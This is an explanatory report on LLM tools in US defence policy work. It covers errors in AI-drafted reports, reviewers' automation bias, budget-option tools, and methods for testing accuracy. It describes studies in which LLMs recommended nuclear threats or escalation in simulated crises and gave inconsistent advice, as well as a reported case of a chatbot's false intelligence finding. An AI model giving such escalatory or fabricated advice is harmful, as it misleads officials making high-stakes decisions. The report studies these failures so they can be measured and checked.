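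Omissions are harder to find. In the helicopter example, suppose the uploaded files include an audit showing that a depot had lost track of a third of its stock, and the draft does not mention it. Every sentence in the draft could be true and correctly cited, and the report would still mislead Congress. Checking the draft line by line cannot reveal the omission, so somebody has to read the files, or at least know that the audit exists.

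An LLM can also make a doubtful statement look certain. According to a CNN investigation described in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a US special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo during the Iran war in spring 2026. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other report. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation against the ship when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

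The account comes from anonymous sources. A DoD official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. Although this was an intelligence failure, the second step could happen in any policy office. For example, someone could paste in the rough note "one depot thinks this may be a software fault" and get back a paragraph in the department's usual style stating that "a software fault caused the shortage".

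### Review as a filter

Human review reduces the number of errors but rarely removes them all. The number left depends on how many the draft contained and what share of them the reviewer detects:

errors left = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose that a report contains 200 factual claims and that the LLM gets 3% of them wrong. Six errors enter the draft. A reviewer who detects 70% of them leaves

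6 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.8

errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that the signed report contains none at all is (1 − 0.03 × 0.3)²⁰⁰, or about 16%.

Nobody has published an error rate for DoD's drafts, so the 3% is only an assumption. Counts from two published documents give some idea of what is possible. Outside researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 (5%) in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and reporters found that at least six of the 67 academic citations (9%) in South Africa's draft national AI policy were fabricated, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. These rates are probably higher than a typical draft's, because the documents attracted attention for being bad and the counts cover only references, not every factual claim. ENISA's errors may not all have come from AI.

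| Share of 200 claims wrong | Errors in the draft | Left if review detects 50% | Left if it detects 70% | Left if it detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3% | 6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 9% | 18 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Detecting 70% of errors takes time. If it takes three minutes to find the source for a claim and compare the two, checking 200 claims takes ten hours, twice the five hours Michael gave for the whole report. If his five hours already included checking at this speed, the officer could have checked at most 100 claims, with no time left to write prompts or read the draft.

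Five hours of drafting and ten of checking total 15 hours, which is still far below 200. But managers who have heard "five hours" may plan for only five, and rules that require staff to verify AI output are of little use if the schedule leaves no time for it.

The type of error matters as well as the number, but a wrong page number and a wrong budget total each count as one error in the formula. The citation errors in South Africa's policy were serious enough for the government to withdraw it 17 days after publication, and the responsible minister promised consequences for those in charge of "drafting and quality assurance", according to Scroll.in.

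Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, says staff should review an LLM's work as they would an intern's, and McMahan compares the LLM to a keen young officer. This is sensible advice on how much to trust a draft, but it can mislead reviewers about where to look for errors. Interns tend to make more mistakes when they are unsure, and their writing often shows their uncertainty, whereas an LLM writes just as smoothly around an invented figure as around a correct one. An intern can also usually explain where a number came from, but an LLM may invent the explanation too.

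### Evidence on automation bias

The 70% detection rate may be optimistic because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias using a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified images of aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

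People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a concern for DoD, which has given chatbots to more than a million people in under a year, because an hour of training could move someone from distrust to overconfidence. But the result is only suggestive, because the participants were members of the public and judging a picture of an aircraft is quite different from checking a report against files.

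An experiment with doctors comes closer because it involved professionals and text from an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

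Doctors who saw only the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3%, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. The sample was small, and diagnosis isn't the same as checking a report. Still, the errors misled many of these doctors even though they had 20 hours of training, compared with the one hour that Michael described.

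Reviewers may also check less carefully as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Giving the review to a senior official may therefore not solve the problem, particularly if that official has seen many good drafts in a row.

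A more accurate model can leave fewer errors in the signed report even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a draft contains 200 claims. A new model gets 1% of them wrong instead of 3%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of the errors instead of 70%. The draft then contains two errors instead of six, and the signed report contains an average of 1.2 instead of 1.8. The detection rate would have to fall to 10% before the new model left as many errors as the old one. But the remaining errors may be subtler, and reviewers who rarely find anything may eventually stop looking.

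No one appears to have published a comparable experiment on defence officials checking AI-drafted reports. DoD could run one fairly cheaply by giving staff drafts with known errors and counting how many of the errors they find.

### AI drafts and overworked staff

People make mistakes too, so an AI draft should be compared with what the same office would have produced without it. Glassman's team was short-staffed and, without the tool, might have copied last year's text and hurriedly updated the figures, or sent the report late. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support. In this controlled experiment, law students completed six legal tasks with a RAG-based research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI.

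Both o1-preview and the RAG tool improved the quality of students' work and made them significantly more productive on five of the six tasks, by between 34% and 140%. Drafting persuasive letters was among the tasks with the largest gains. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while those who used the RAG tool, which works from real sources, had roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. Newer models have since overtaken o1-preview, so the results probably understate what current tools can do.

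Whether the same holds in DoD depends on what staff do with the time they save. Suppose an overworked team writes the helicopter report by hand, gets 2% of its 200 claims wrong and has no time to check them, so four errors reach Congress. An AI draft with ten hours of checking would take far less time and leave 1.8 errors, but without checking it would leave six. AI-drafted reports can therefore contain fewer errors than those tired staff write alone, but in this example only if someone checks the draft.

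Glassman's own account suggests why that might not happen. He said that DoD had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme and that the conflict with Iran had added to the workload. Such an office needs to spend the time AI saves on other work. It may also have lost the people who would have recognised an outdated manual or remembered the missing audit.

Writing a report also teaches the writer about the subject. Someone who has spent 200 hours on spare parts will probably notice a figure that looks wrong next year, but someone who has spent five hours on prompts may not. The office could gradually lose the knowledge its reviews depend on. This is a prediction, and an office could prevent the loss by using some of the saved time to visit the depots or study the data.

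### Remedies compared

The easiest remedy is to have software check that every cited document exists. That would have caught Colonel Jones's article and probably most of the invented papers in the Deloitte reports, but staff would still have to compare each claim with its source.

The LLM can link each claim to its supporting passage as it drafts, which makes this comparison faster because the reviewer can open the passage next to the sentence. If this cuts each check from three minutes to one, 200 claims take three hours and 20 minutes instead of ten hours. The links can be wrong, as citations in RAG answers can, so they help only if the reviewer opens them. A page full of links may discourage checking, because it looks as though somebody has already checked the claims.

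A second reader can catch some of the errors the first missed. If a draft contains six errors and each reader independently catches 70% of them, an average of 1.8 remain after the first reader and 0.54 after the second. But both readers may miss the same errors, for instance because they trust the same outdated regulation. If the second reader catches only 30% of what the first missed, 1.26 errors remain.

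| Method | Errors left on average | Drafting and checking time |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 6 | 5 hours |
| One reader | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| One reader with source links | 1.8 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Two readers, independent | 0.54 | 25 hours |
| Two readers who tend to miss the same errors | 1.26 | 25 hours |
| Two readers with source links, independent | 0.54 | 11 hours 40 minutes |

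If source links save time without changing the detection rate, as assumed in the table, two readers with links take less time than one reader without them and leave fewer errors. It may therefore be best to use the time saved to add a second reader.

The second reader should not see the first reader's corrections before reading the draft, since someone who sees a page of corrections may assume the rest is fine. Better still, the second reader could use the statute and the main source files to list what the report should contain before opening the draft. This is the only method here with a good chance of finding the missing audit. A second LLM can do some of the same work cheaply, but it should get the source files as well as the draft. Otherwise it can only judge whether the draft sounds plausible.

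None of these detection rates is known for any DoD office, but a manager can estimate one by planting errors. If the manager changes ten figures in a draft before review and the reader finds four, the detection rate is probably closer to 40% than to 70%, although ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before the official signs.

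## Comparing budget and strategy options

Tools that compare options forecast what each would cost or achieve, and some recommend one. These outputs are harder to check than the figures in a draft report, which an officer can compare with the source files. Events may eventually show whether a forecast was right, but a recommendation, such as which of two Army bases to close, often has no reference answer because it also depends on what the department values.

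Suppose planners score two bases out of 10. Base A gets 9 for cost and 5 for readiness, while base B gets 5 and 8. If w is the weight given to cost, the totals are

A = 9w + 5(1 − w)

B = 5w + 8(1 − w)

and A wins if w is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. An LLM that recommends A has in effect given cost more than 43% of the weight, even if its answer never mentions weights. Two careful officials could agree on all four scores and still choose different bases.

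### Project ARIA

The Army is building tools of this kind under Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence). The project followed a September 2025 exercise where Army leaders presented problems to technology companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026). One of its three teams, Team Gray, is creating AI agents to automate planning, programming, budgeting and execution, the process through which the Army decides what to fund and spends the money. In the announcement, the Army promises "faster, better-informed decisions" but gives no accuracy figures.

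The team first had to clean up the data. David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army, said in Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* that many of the Army's business systems are old, do not share data and rely on manual data entry. Staff moved databases to a cloud system that AI tools could access and began closing the old ones. Fitzgerald expected the change to save close to $100 million in fiscal year 2026 and about $70 million in 2027. Those savings come from running fewer systems, so they are not evidence that the AI tools give good advice.

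Errors in a database remain after it is moved. *Dirty Data*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, describes an analysis of 196,516 observations of 4,097 bulldozers. More than 82% of the observations were useless, and the records for about 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as distance readings that went down. Bulldozer records may be worse than budget records, but a tool that compares maintenance options would depend on data like these.

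Team Gray wants senior leaders to be able to ask "what if" questions, such as how a change in the number of troops would affect the munitions the Army can buy. Staff now work out the answers by hand, which can take weeks. Fitzgerald also said that officials can see how money is allocated but often not why. An LLM can help explain an allocation only if somebody recorded the reasons, since it may otherwise invent them.

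In his main example of success, the tool took a few minutes to gather information on the Army's activities and resources at a site in Africa, to inform decisions about bases. Three resource managers took about two weeks to gather the same information. Federal News Network quotes him as saying that the results were "very similar" and that the AI was "probably a little more accurate". This is stronger evidence than most claims of time saved, because people did the same job separately. But he did not say how anyone judged accuracy, and the Army does not appear to have published either version. The comparison also tested only the collection of facts, which can be checked against a correct answer, and not forecasting or choosing between bases.

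### The sums and the explanation

A "what if" tool probably needs an arithmetic model to calculate the result and an LLM to turn the question into inputs and explain the output. Neither the Army nor Fitzgerald has described how Team Gray divides the work between them. This matters because the arithmetic is much easier to check than the LLM's work.

Suppose the Army adds 5,000 soldiers at $120,000 each a year, takes the money from munitions and pays $2 million per missile:

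5,000 × $120,000 = $600 million

$600 million ÷ $2 million = 300 fewer missiles

Anyone with the inputs can repeat this calculation, get the same answer, and see how much each assumption matters. For example, raising the assumed cost per soldier from $100,000 to $140,000 increases the loss from 250 missiles to 350.

"Add 5,000 soldiers" is ambiguous, and the LLM may start calculating without telling the user which meaning it chose. The soldiers could all serve for the whole first year, or they could join evenly over it. If they join evenly, the Army pays for an average of only 2,500 of them that year, and the loss is 150 missiles. The LLM can also describe the result misleadingly. "A modest reduction in munitions" would be fair if the Army had planned to buy 6,000 missiles, but not if it had planned to buy 1,000.

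A forecast can be poor even when the arithmetic is correct. If the Army cut 5,000 soldiers instead, the same formula would give a figure of 300 extra missiles, even if the factory could build only 100 more. An analyst who knows the factory would notice the problem from a list of assumptions, but probably not from a fluent paragraph. The tool should therefore show the inputs, the formula and the limits it applied next to the LLM's explanation. The LLM should pass the numbers to a separate program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

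### LLMs as foreign policy advisers

No one appears to have published a test of LLMs on defence budget options. Researchers have tested them far more on foreign policy, where the advice doesn't rest on arithmetic. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

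When given only two options, three of the models recommended force for the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Whoever writes the list of options also partly determines the advice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of those three models, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that was also an option.

Those models are now obsolete. In August 2026 the same two organisations published a successor study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Just over half were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about whether a state should cooperate on arms control, act against another state's nuclear programme or build nuclear weapons itself. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random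 order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs, escalation | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, escalation | Same answer in all five runs, arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% |
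| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Across all eight models, a model's five answers to the same question matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An official who asked once would have seen only one of these answers. Consistency did not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

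A model's advice on one subject poorly predicted its advice on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against arms control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

The recommendations still varied by country, but the pattern had changed. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The apparent reversal of the earlier result for the United States may be due to the benchmarks' different models, scenarios and options. Jensen and colleagues don't call differences between countries bias, because states have different doctrines. A quarter of the answers for China, for instance, mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

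### Sensitivity to wording

Multiple-choice tests make answers easy to compare, but staff usually ask for advice in prose. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five LLMs to advise a president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared all 190 pairs with BERTScore, which uses an embedding model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning:

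inconsistency = 1 − average BERTScore of all pairs

The score measures how much two texts differ, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial on general questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 as a sign of some real difference, and all five models scored above it. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, both involved going to the United Nations, but one included withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and the other included spending $200 million to speed up automated defences.

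The researchers also removed the randomness in how the models choose words and reworded the question instead. According to their abstract, rewording that keeps the meaning can cause more inconsistency than this randomness. In their detailed results, however, such rewording caused only about as much inconsistency as a low setting of temperature, which controls the randomness. The effects were larger when they changed the crisis, the country or the adviser's role, but different advice may be reasonable in those cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

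Framing had smaller effects in the newer benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

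Users can also deliberately change a model's advice by changing the prompt or settings. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), LLMs acted as eight countries, and all five models tested tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the temperature setting almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

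Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can control some of the behaviour that alarmed earlier researchers. But if a sentence in the prompt can more than halve the aggressiveness of the advice, an officer who favours a tougher line could presumably write the opposite sentence. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the study can't show whether the calmer advice was better.

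### Simulated crises and staff work

In the best-known recent simulation, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. King's College London reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios (*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, which also includes alerts and posturing. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases came from a rule that randomly made some moves more extreme than the model had chosen.

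The effect of deadlines is more interesting for planners. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The 17% seems to be one game in six, and Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

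Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames played by LLMs provide data on LLMs and not on how people behave in a crisis. They also find the escalation in these games unsurprising, because the models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. They think LLMs are better used to write scenarios, help human players think through an opponent's responses, and analyse notes after a game.

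Choosing between two depots has little in common with a nuclear crisis, so the escalation rates in these studies do not indicate how often a budget tool will be wrong. The models studied also lacked the documents, instructions and calculating software that a budget office would add.

However, an official who takes advice from an LLM needs data on LLMs, and these studies show that the advice can depend on the options listed, the wording, the country named and perhaps the deadline. A planner's question about depots has most of these features too. The effect may be small when one option is clearly cheaper, and larger when the options are close and the choice depends on judgement, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested on budget questions.

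### Backtesting

Backtesting means giving a tool only the information that was available before a past decision and comparing its forecast with what happened. It works best on narrow questions with clear outcomes, such as whether a contract will underspend. According to the trade site Cloud Wars, the Army built AI models to predict this so that officials could move the money elsewhere. The predictions can be checked against actual spending once each contract closes.

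If the tool gives probabilities, a tester can use the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the contract underspent and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose 20 of 100 contracts underspend. A forecaster who gives every contract a 20% chance scores 0.16 without knowing anything about any of them. A tool gives 30 contracts a 60% chance, and 15 of those underspend. It gives the other 70 a 5% chance, and five of those underspend. Its score is about 0.125, so it has learned something. Without the simple forecast for comparison, 0.125 would mean little.

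An LLM's training data may already include the outcome it is being tested on. For example, a 2026 model asked to forecast the cost of a warship programme as if it were 2019 may draw on later news reports of the overrun. Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that LLMs cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cut-off. Tests that use unpublished contract data carry less of this risk than tests that use famous programmes.

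The test itself can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search limited to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which still returned an article on how the Electoral College works. That article was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day. The choice of questions can have a similar effect. Staff who write a test today may pick programmes they remember, often because those programmes went badly, so a tool that always predicts trouble would score well.

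Recording forecasts before the outcome is known avoids all of these problems, but it takes longer, and somebody has to keep the record for years. The U.S. Army's call for further ARIA projects, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*, asked nominators to name a long-term owner for each tool. That owner would be the obvious person to keep the record.

Backtesting can't show whether the Army chose the right option. If the Army kept base A and closed base B, it will learn what A cost but not what keeping B would have cost.

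### Asking again

Asking a model the same question several times is easy and doesn't require knowing how the chosen option turned out. However, unanimity is a strict standard for judging the results. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing an option on each independent run, it has only a 59% chance of choosing that option in all five of five runs. Reporting how often each option came up is therefore more useful than reporting whether the runs were unanimous.

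Staff should also make changes that ought not to affect the answer, which can include rewording the question, renaming the options and reversing their order. In the 2026 benchmark's arms control questions, Llama chose the option listed second 65% of the time. Random ordering evened out this bias over thousands of questions, but a planner who asks once and lists a favourite second would get an answer biased towards it.

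Adding "none of the above" to the options given to a model shows whether the list omits an answer it would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues did this for a sample of questions, the models chose "none of the above" in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Similarly, a tool asked to choose between two depots might recommend keeping both at reduced size if it could reject the listed options.

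A tool that always recommended the first depot, regardless of the facts, would pass most of these tests, so staff also need to change a fact that should matter. If they double the first depot's running costs and neither the recommendation nor its reasons change, the tool is probably not using the figures.

### Expert panels

A panel of experts can judge whether advice is reasonable even when nobody can prove it right. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers to their scenarios, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need many of them. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a US–China crisis in which LLMs were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. An office could learn from such a result that its tool differs from the people whose judgement it supplements, although the result doesn't prove that the experts were right.

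The experts should answer separately and before they see the tool's recommendation, because automation bias could otherwise pull them towards it. If ten planners split six to four between two depots, the less popular one is still a defensible recommendation. If all ten reject the tool's choice, staff should check the reasons for it. The tool may have included a cost that the planners all missed, or used an old price.

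The panel should also record its estimates and weights, because disagreements over them need different remedies. More data could help planners whose estimates of a depot's annual cost run from $20 million to $80 million. Planners who agree that it will cost $40 million a year but disagree about how much weight to give readiness need a decision from a senior official. A rule that LLMs must be ideologically neutral would not set that weight.

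## Testing the tools before and after release

Most questions about a travel or enlistment rule have a right answer, so an office can measure how often a tool gives it. DoD requires evidence before it puts software on its networks, but that evidence is mainly about security, so a tool can meet the requirement without anyone having checked its answers.

### What an Impact Level certifies

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide for suppliers, sets out four Impact Levels:

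| Impact Level | Information covered |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that is not controlled |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The Defense Information Systems Agency evaluates each service and grants a provisional authorisation. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, Google's Level 5 authorisation lets customers use particular Google products to process and store the types of information in the third row. An official must then approve the finished system for use by granting an authority to operate.

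Security helps accuracy in one way, by preventing intruders from adding forged rules to the corpus. But moving a chatbot from Level 5 to Level 6 would let it process secret directives without making it interpret them more accurately.

People easily confuse the two kinds of approval. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official account of the GenAI.mil launch, mentions that the tool reminds users to double-check everything for accuracy. Lopez then writes that Secretary Hegseth "provided that validation", but Hegseth had only sent an email telling staff to use the tool every day.

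### Designing a test

A test has to start from a use specific enough to score. For example, a tester can mark whether a tool tells travellers which deadline applies to their claim and cites the governing paragraph, but not whether it "helps with travel policy".

Test questions should come from real work, such as a random sample of emails to the travel help desk. Testers should keep the original wording, even if a question leaves out an essential fact, as the captain's did. The test should also include some questions that no rule covers.

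Two specialists from the policy owner's office then write reference answers separately, and the owner settles any differences. If the owner decides the rule is ambiguous, the reference answer should give both readings. Each answer also needs the date and paragraph of the rule it relies on, so that staff can find and correct the answer when the rule changes.

Testers should mark the answer and the citation separately and keep the results for each question. Suppose a tool answers 300 questions:

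| | Governing paragraph cited | Wrong paragraph or none cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 255 | 24 | 279 |
| Answer wrong | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 267 | 33 | 300 |

The tool gives the right answer 93% of the time and cites the governing paragraph 89% of the time, but it does both in only 85% of its answers. If a supplier reported only the first two figures, the third could be anywhere from 82% to 89%. Of the 21 wrong answers, the 12 that cite the right paragraph are less dangerous than the nine that don't, because a reader who opens the cited paragraph may notice the mistake.

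Some errors also do more harm than others. A traveller who is told "five days" when the limit is 30 loses an evening by rushing, but one who is told "30 days" when the limit is five may lose the money. Suppose the office counts each error that is too strict as 1 point and each one that is too generous as 10. Tool A makes 12 errors, nine of them too generous, and scores 3 + 90 = 93. Tool B makes 21 errors, three of them too generous, and scores 18 + 30 = 48, so it is less accurate but safer. Refusals also need a penalty, because otherwise a tool that answered nothing would score zero, the best possible result.

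The office should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a manager who has already promised the tool to staff will be tempted to lower it. Knowing how well people do the same job helps the office choose the mark. If help desk clerks get 6% of these questions wrong, requiring the software to get no more than 1% wrong could keep a useful tool out of service.

### How many questions are enough

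A tool that gets every question right may still have a significant error rate. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent questions would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore allows a true error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n questions without an error, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

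If each of GenAI.mil's half a million daily users asked one question about a rule, even a 1% error rate would mean 5,000 wrong answers a day.

Estimating an error rate takes more questions than showing that it is low. To pin down a rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

For a rate near 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 questions.

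| Finding, at 95% confidence | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate no higher than about 10%, after no errors | 30 |
| Error rate no higher than about 1%, after no errors | 300 |
| Error rate no higher than about 0.1%, after no errors | 3,000 |
| Error rate near 5%, to within two points | 457 |
| Error rate near 5%, to within one point | 1,825 |

Most published tests are much smaller than this. The Australian defence search tool ranked the right document first for 34 of 50 questions, which is consistent with a true rate between about 54% and 79%.

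Small tests can also reject good tools. Suppose an office wants 95% confidence that a tool's true error rate is below 5%. With 300 questions, it can allow no more than eight errors, and a tool with a true rate of 3% would pass only about 45% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the limit rises to 38 errors, and the same tool would pass about 94% of the time.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent and resemble the ones staff will ask. Testing 300 rewordings of 20 questions provides little more evidence than testing the original 20. An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate on one topic. If only 30 of the 300 questions concern allied headquarters, a perfect score on those 30 is still consistent with a 10% error rate for officers like the captain.

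### What DoD's guidance covers

DoD has had sensible guidance on parts of this testing for some time. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) separates tests of the model, of the model within a larger system, and of the whole capability on realistic missions. To test the model in a travel chatbot, evaluators would give the LLM chapter 9 and check whether it applies the 30-day rule. The integration test would check whether the search finds chapter 9. In the operational test, clerks would use the chatbot to answer real travellers' questions.

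CDAO also publishes a checklist, *Testing and Evaluation*, which offices can use to check whether their measures suit the task, whether they monitor the system continuously and whether they have set criteria for retiring it. In December 2024, CDAO released a toolkit on the risks of generative AI, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). These documents help a willing team plan a test, but they are not evidence that any particular team ran one.

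The more demanding test procedures do not cover chatbots. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, took effect on 9 December 2024 and expressly excludes generative AI. The office that wrote it planned to update it once test procedures for generative AI matured. The office then lost about half its staff in cuts that Hegseth ordered in May 2025.

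Some of the manual's methods would still suit a policy chatbot. It provides for an independent set of test data that developers never see and that grows over time. Developers who know the test questions can adjust the software until it passes, perhaps without meaning to, and the score then overstates how well the tool will handle new questions. The manual also requires the test data to allow for input errors, such as a traveller giving the wrong date.

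CDAO has also used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In an exercise it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tried LLMs on military medicine tasks and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Developers can use these reports to find what to fix, but not to estimate an error rate, because the participants were looking for failures rather than asking a representative sample of questions.

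In November 2024, the UK's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. It covers AI systems from planning through to use, so it is broader than an operational test manual. Like the American guidance, it requires evidence to be gathered but does not show how accurate any particular tool is.

### Attempts to build a common test

In February 2024 CDAO gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way to test LLMs for military planning and decisions. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the company promised measures of performance, real-time feedback and test sets for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports.

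Two years later DoD was looking for suppliers again. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for DoD, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for a "harness", software that can run the same tests on any supplier's AI. The harness was to assess new models as suppliers released them. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that it should also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

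This comparison is important for policy work because staff using a tool are not always more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose clerks alone answer 92% of questions correctly and the chatbot alone answers 95%. If the clerks override some of its correct answers and accept most of its wrong ones, together they may reach only 94%. Travellers would then get less accurate answers than the supplier's benchmark suggests.

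According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the tests must also resist gaming, use clear scoring rules and distinguish between levels of performance. The last requirement rules out tests that are too easy. If every model scores 99% on simple questions about travel deadlines, the test cannot help an office choose between them.

DoD does not appear to have published any results from either effort, or any accuracy results for GenAI.mil, the policy search that moved there from GAMECHANGER, or the agents that staff have built. It may have tested these tools internally. Some results could be too sensitive to release, but publishing a figure such as "correct on 93% of 1,000 questions about public travel rules" would reveal little to an adversary and would help staff a good deal in deciding how carefully to check answers.

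### Section 1533

Congress has ordered something more systematic. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires DoD to form a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets these deadlines:

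| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team, under the head of CDAO |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI in each functional area |
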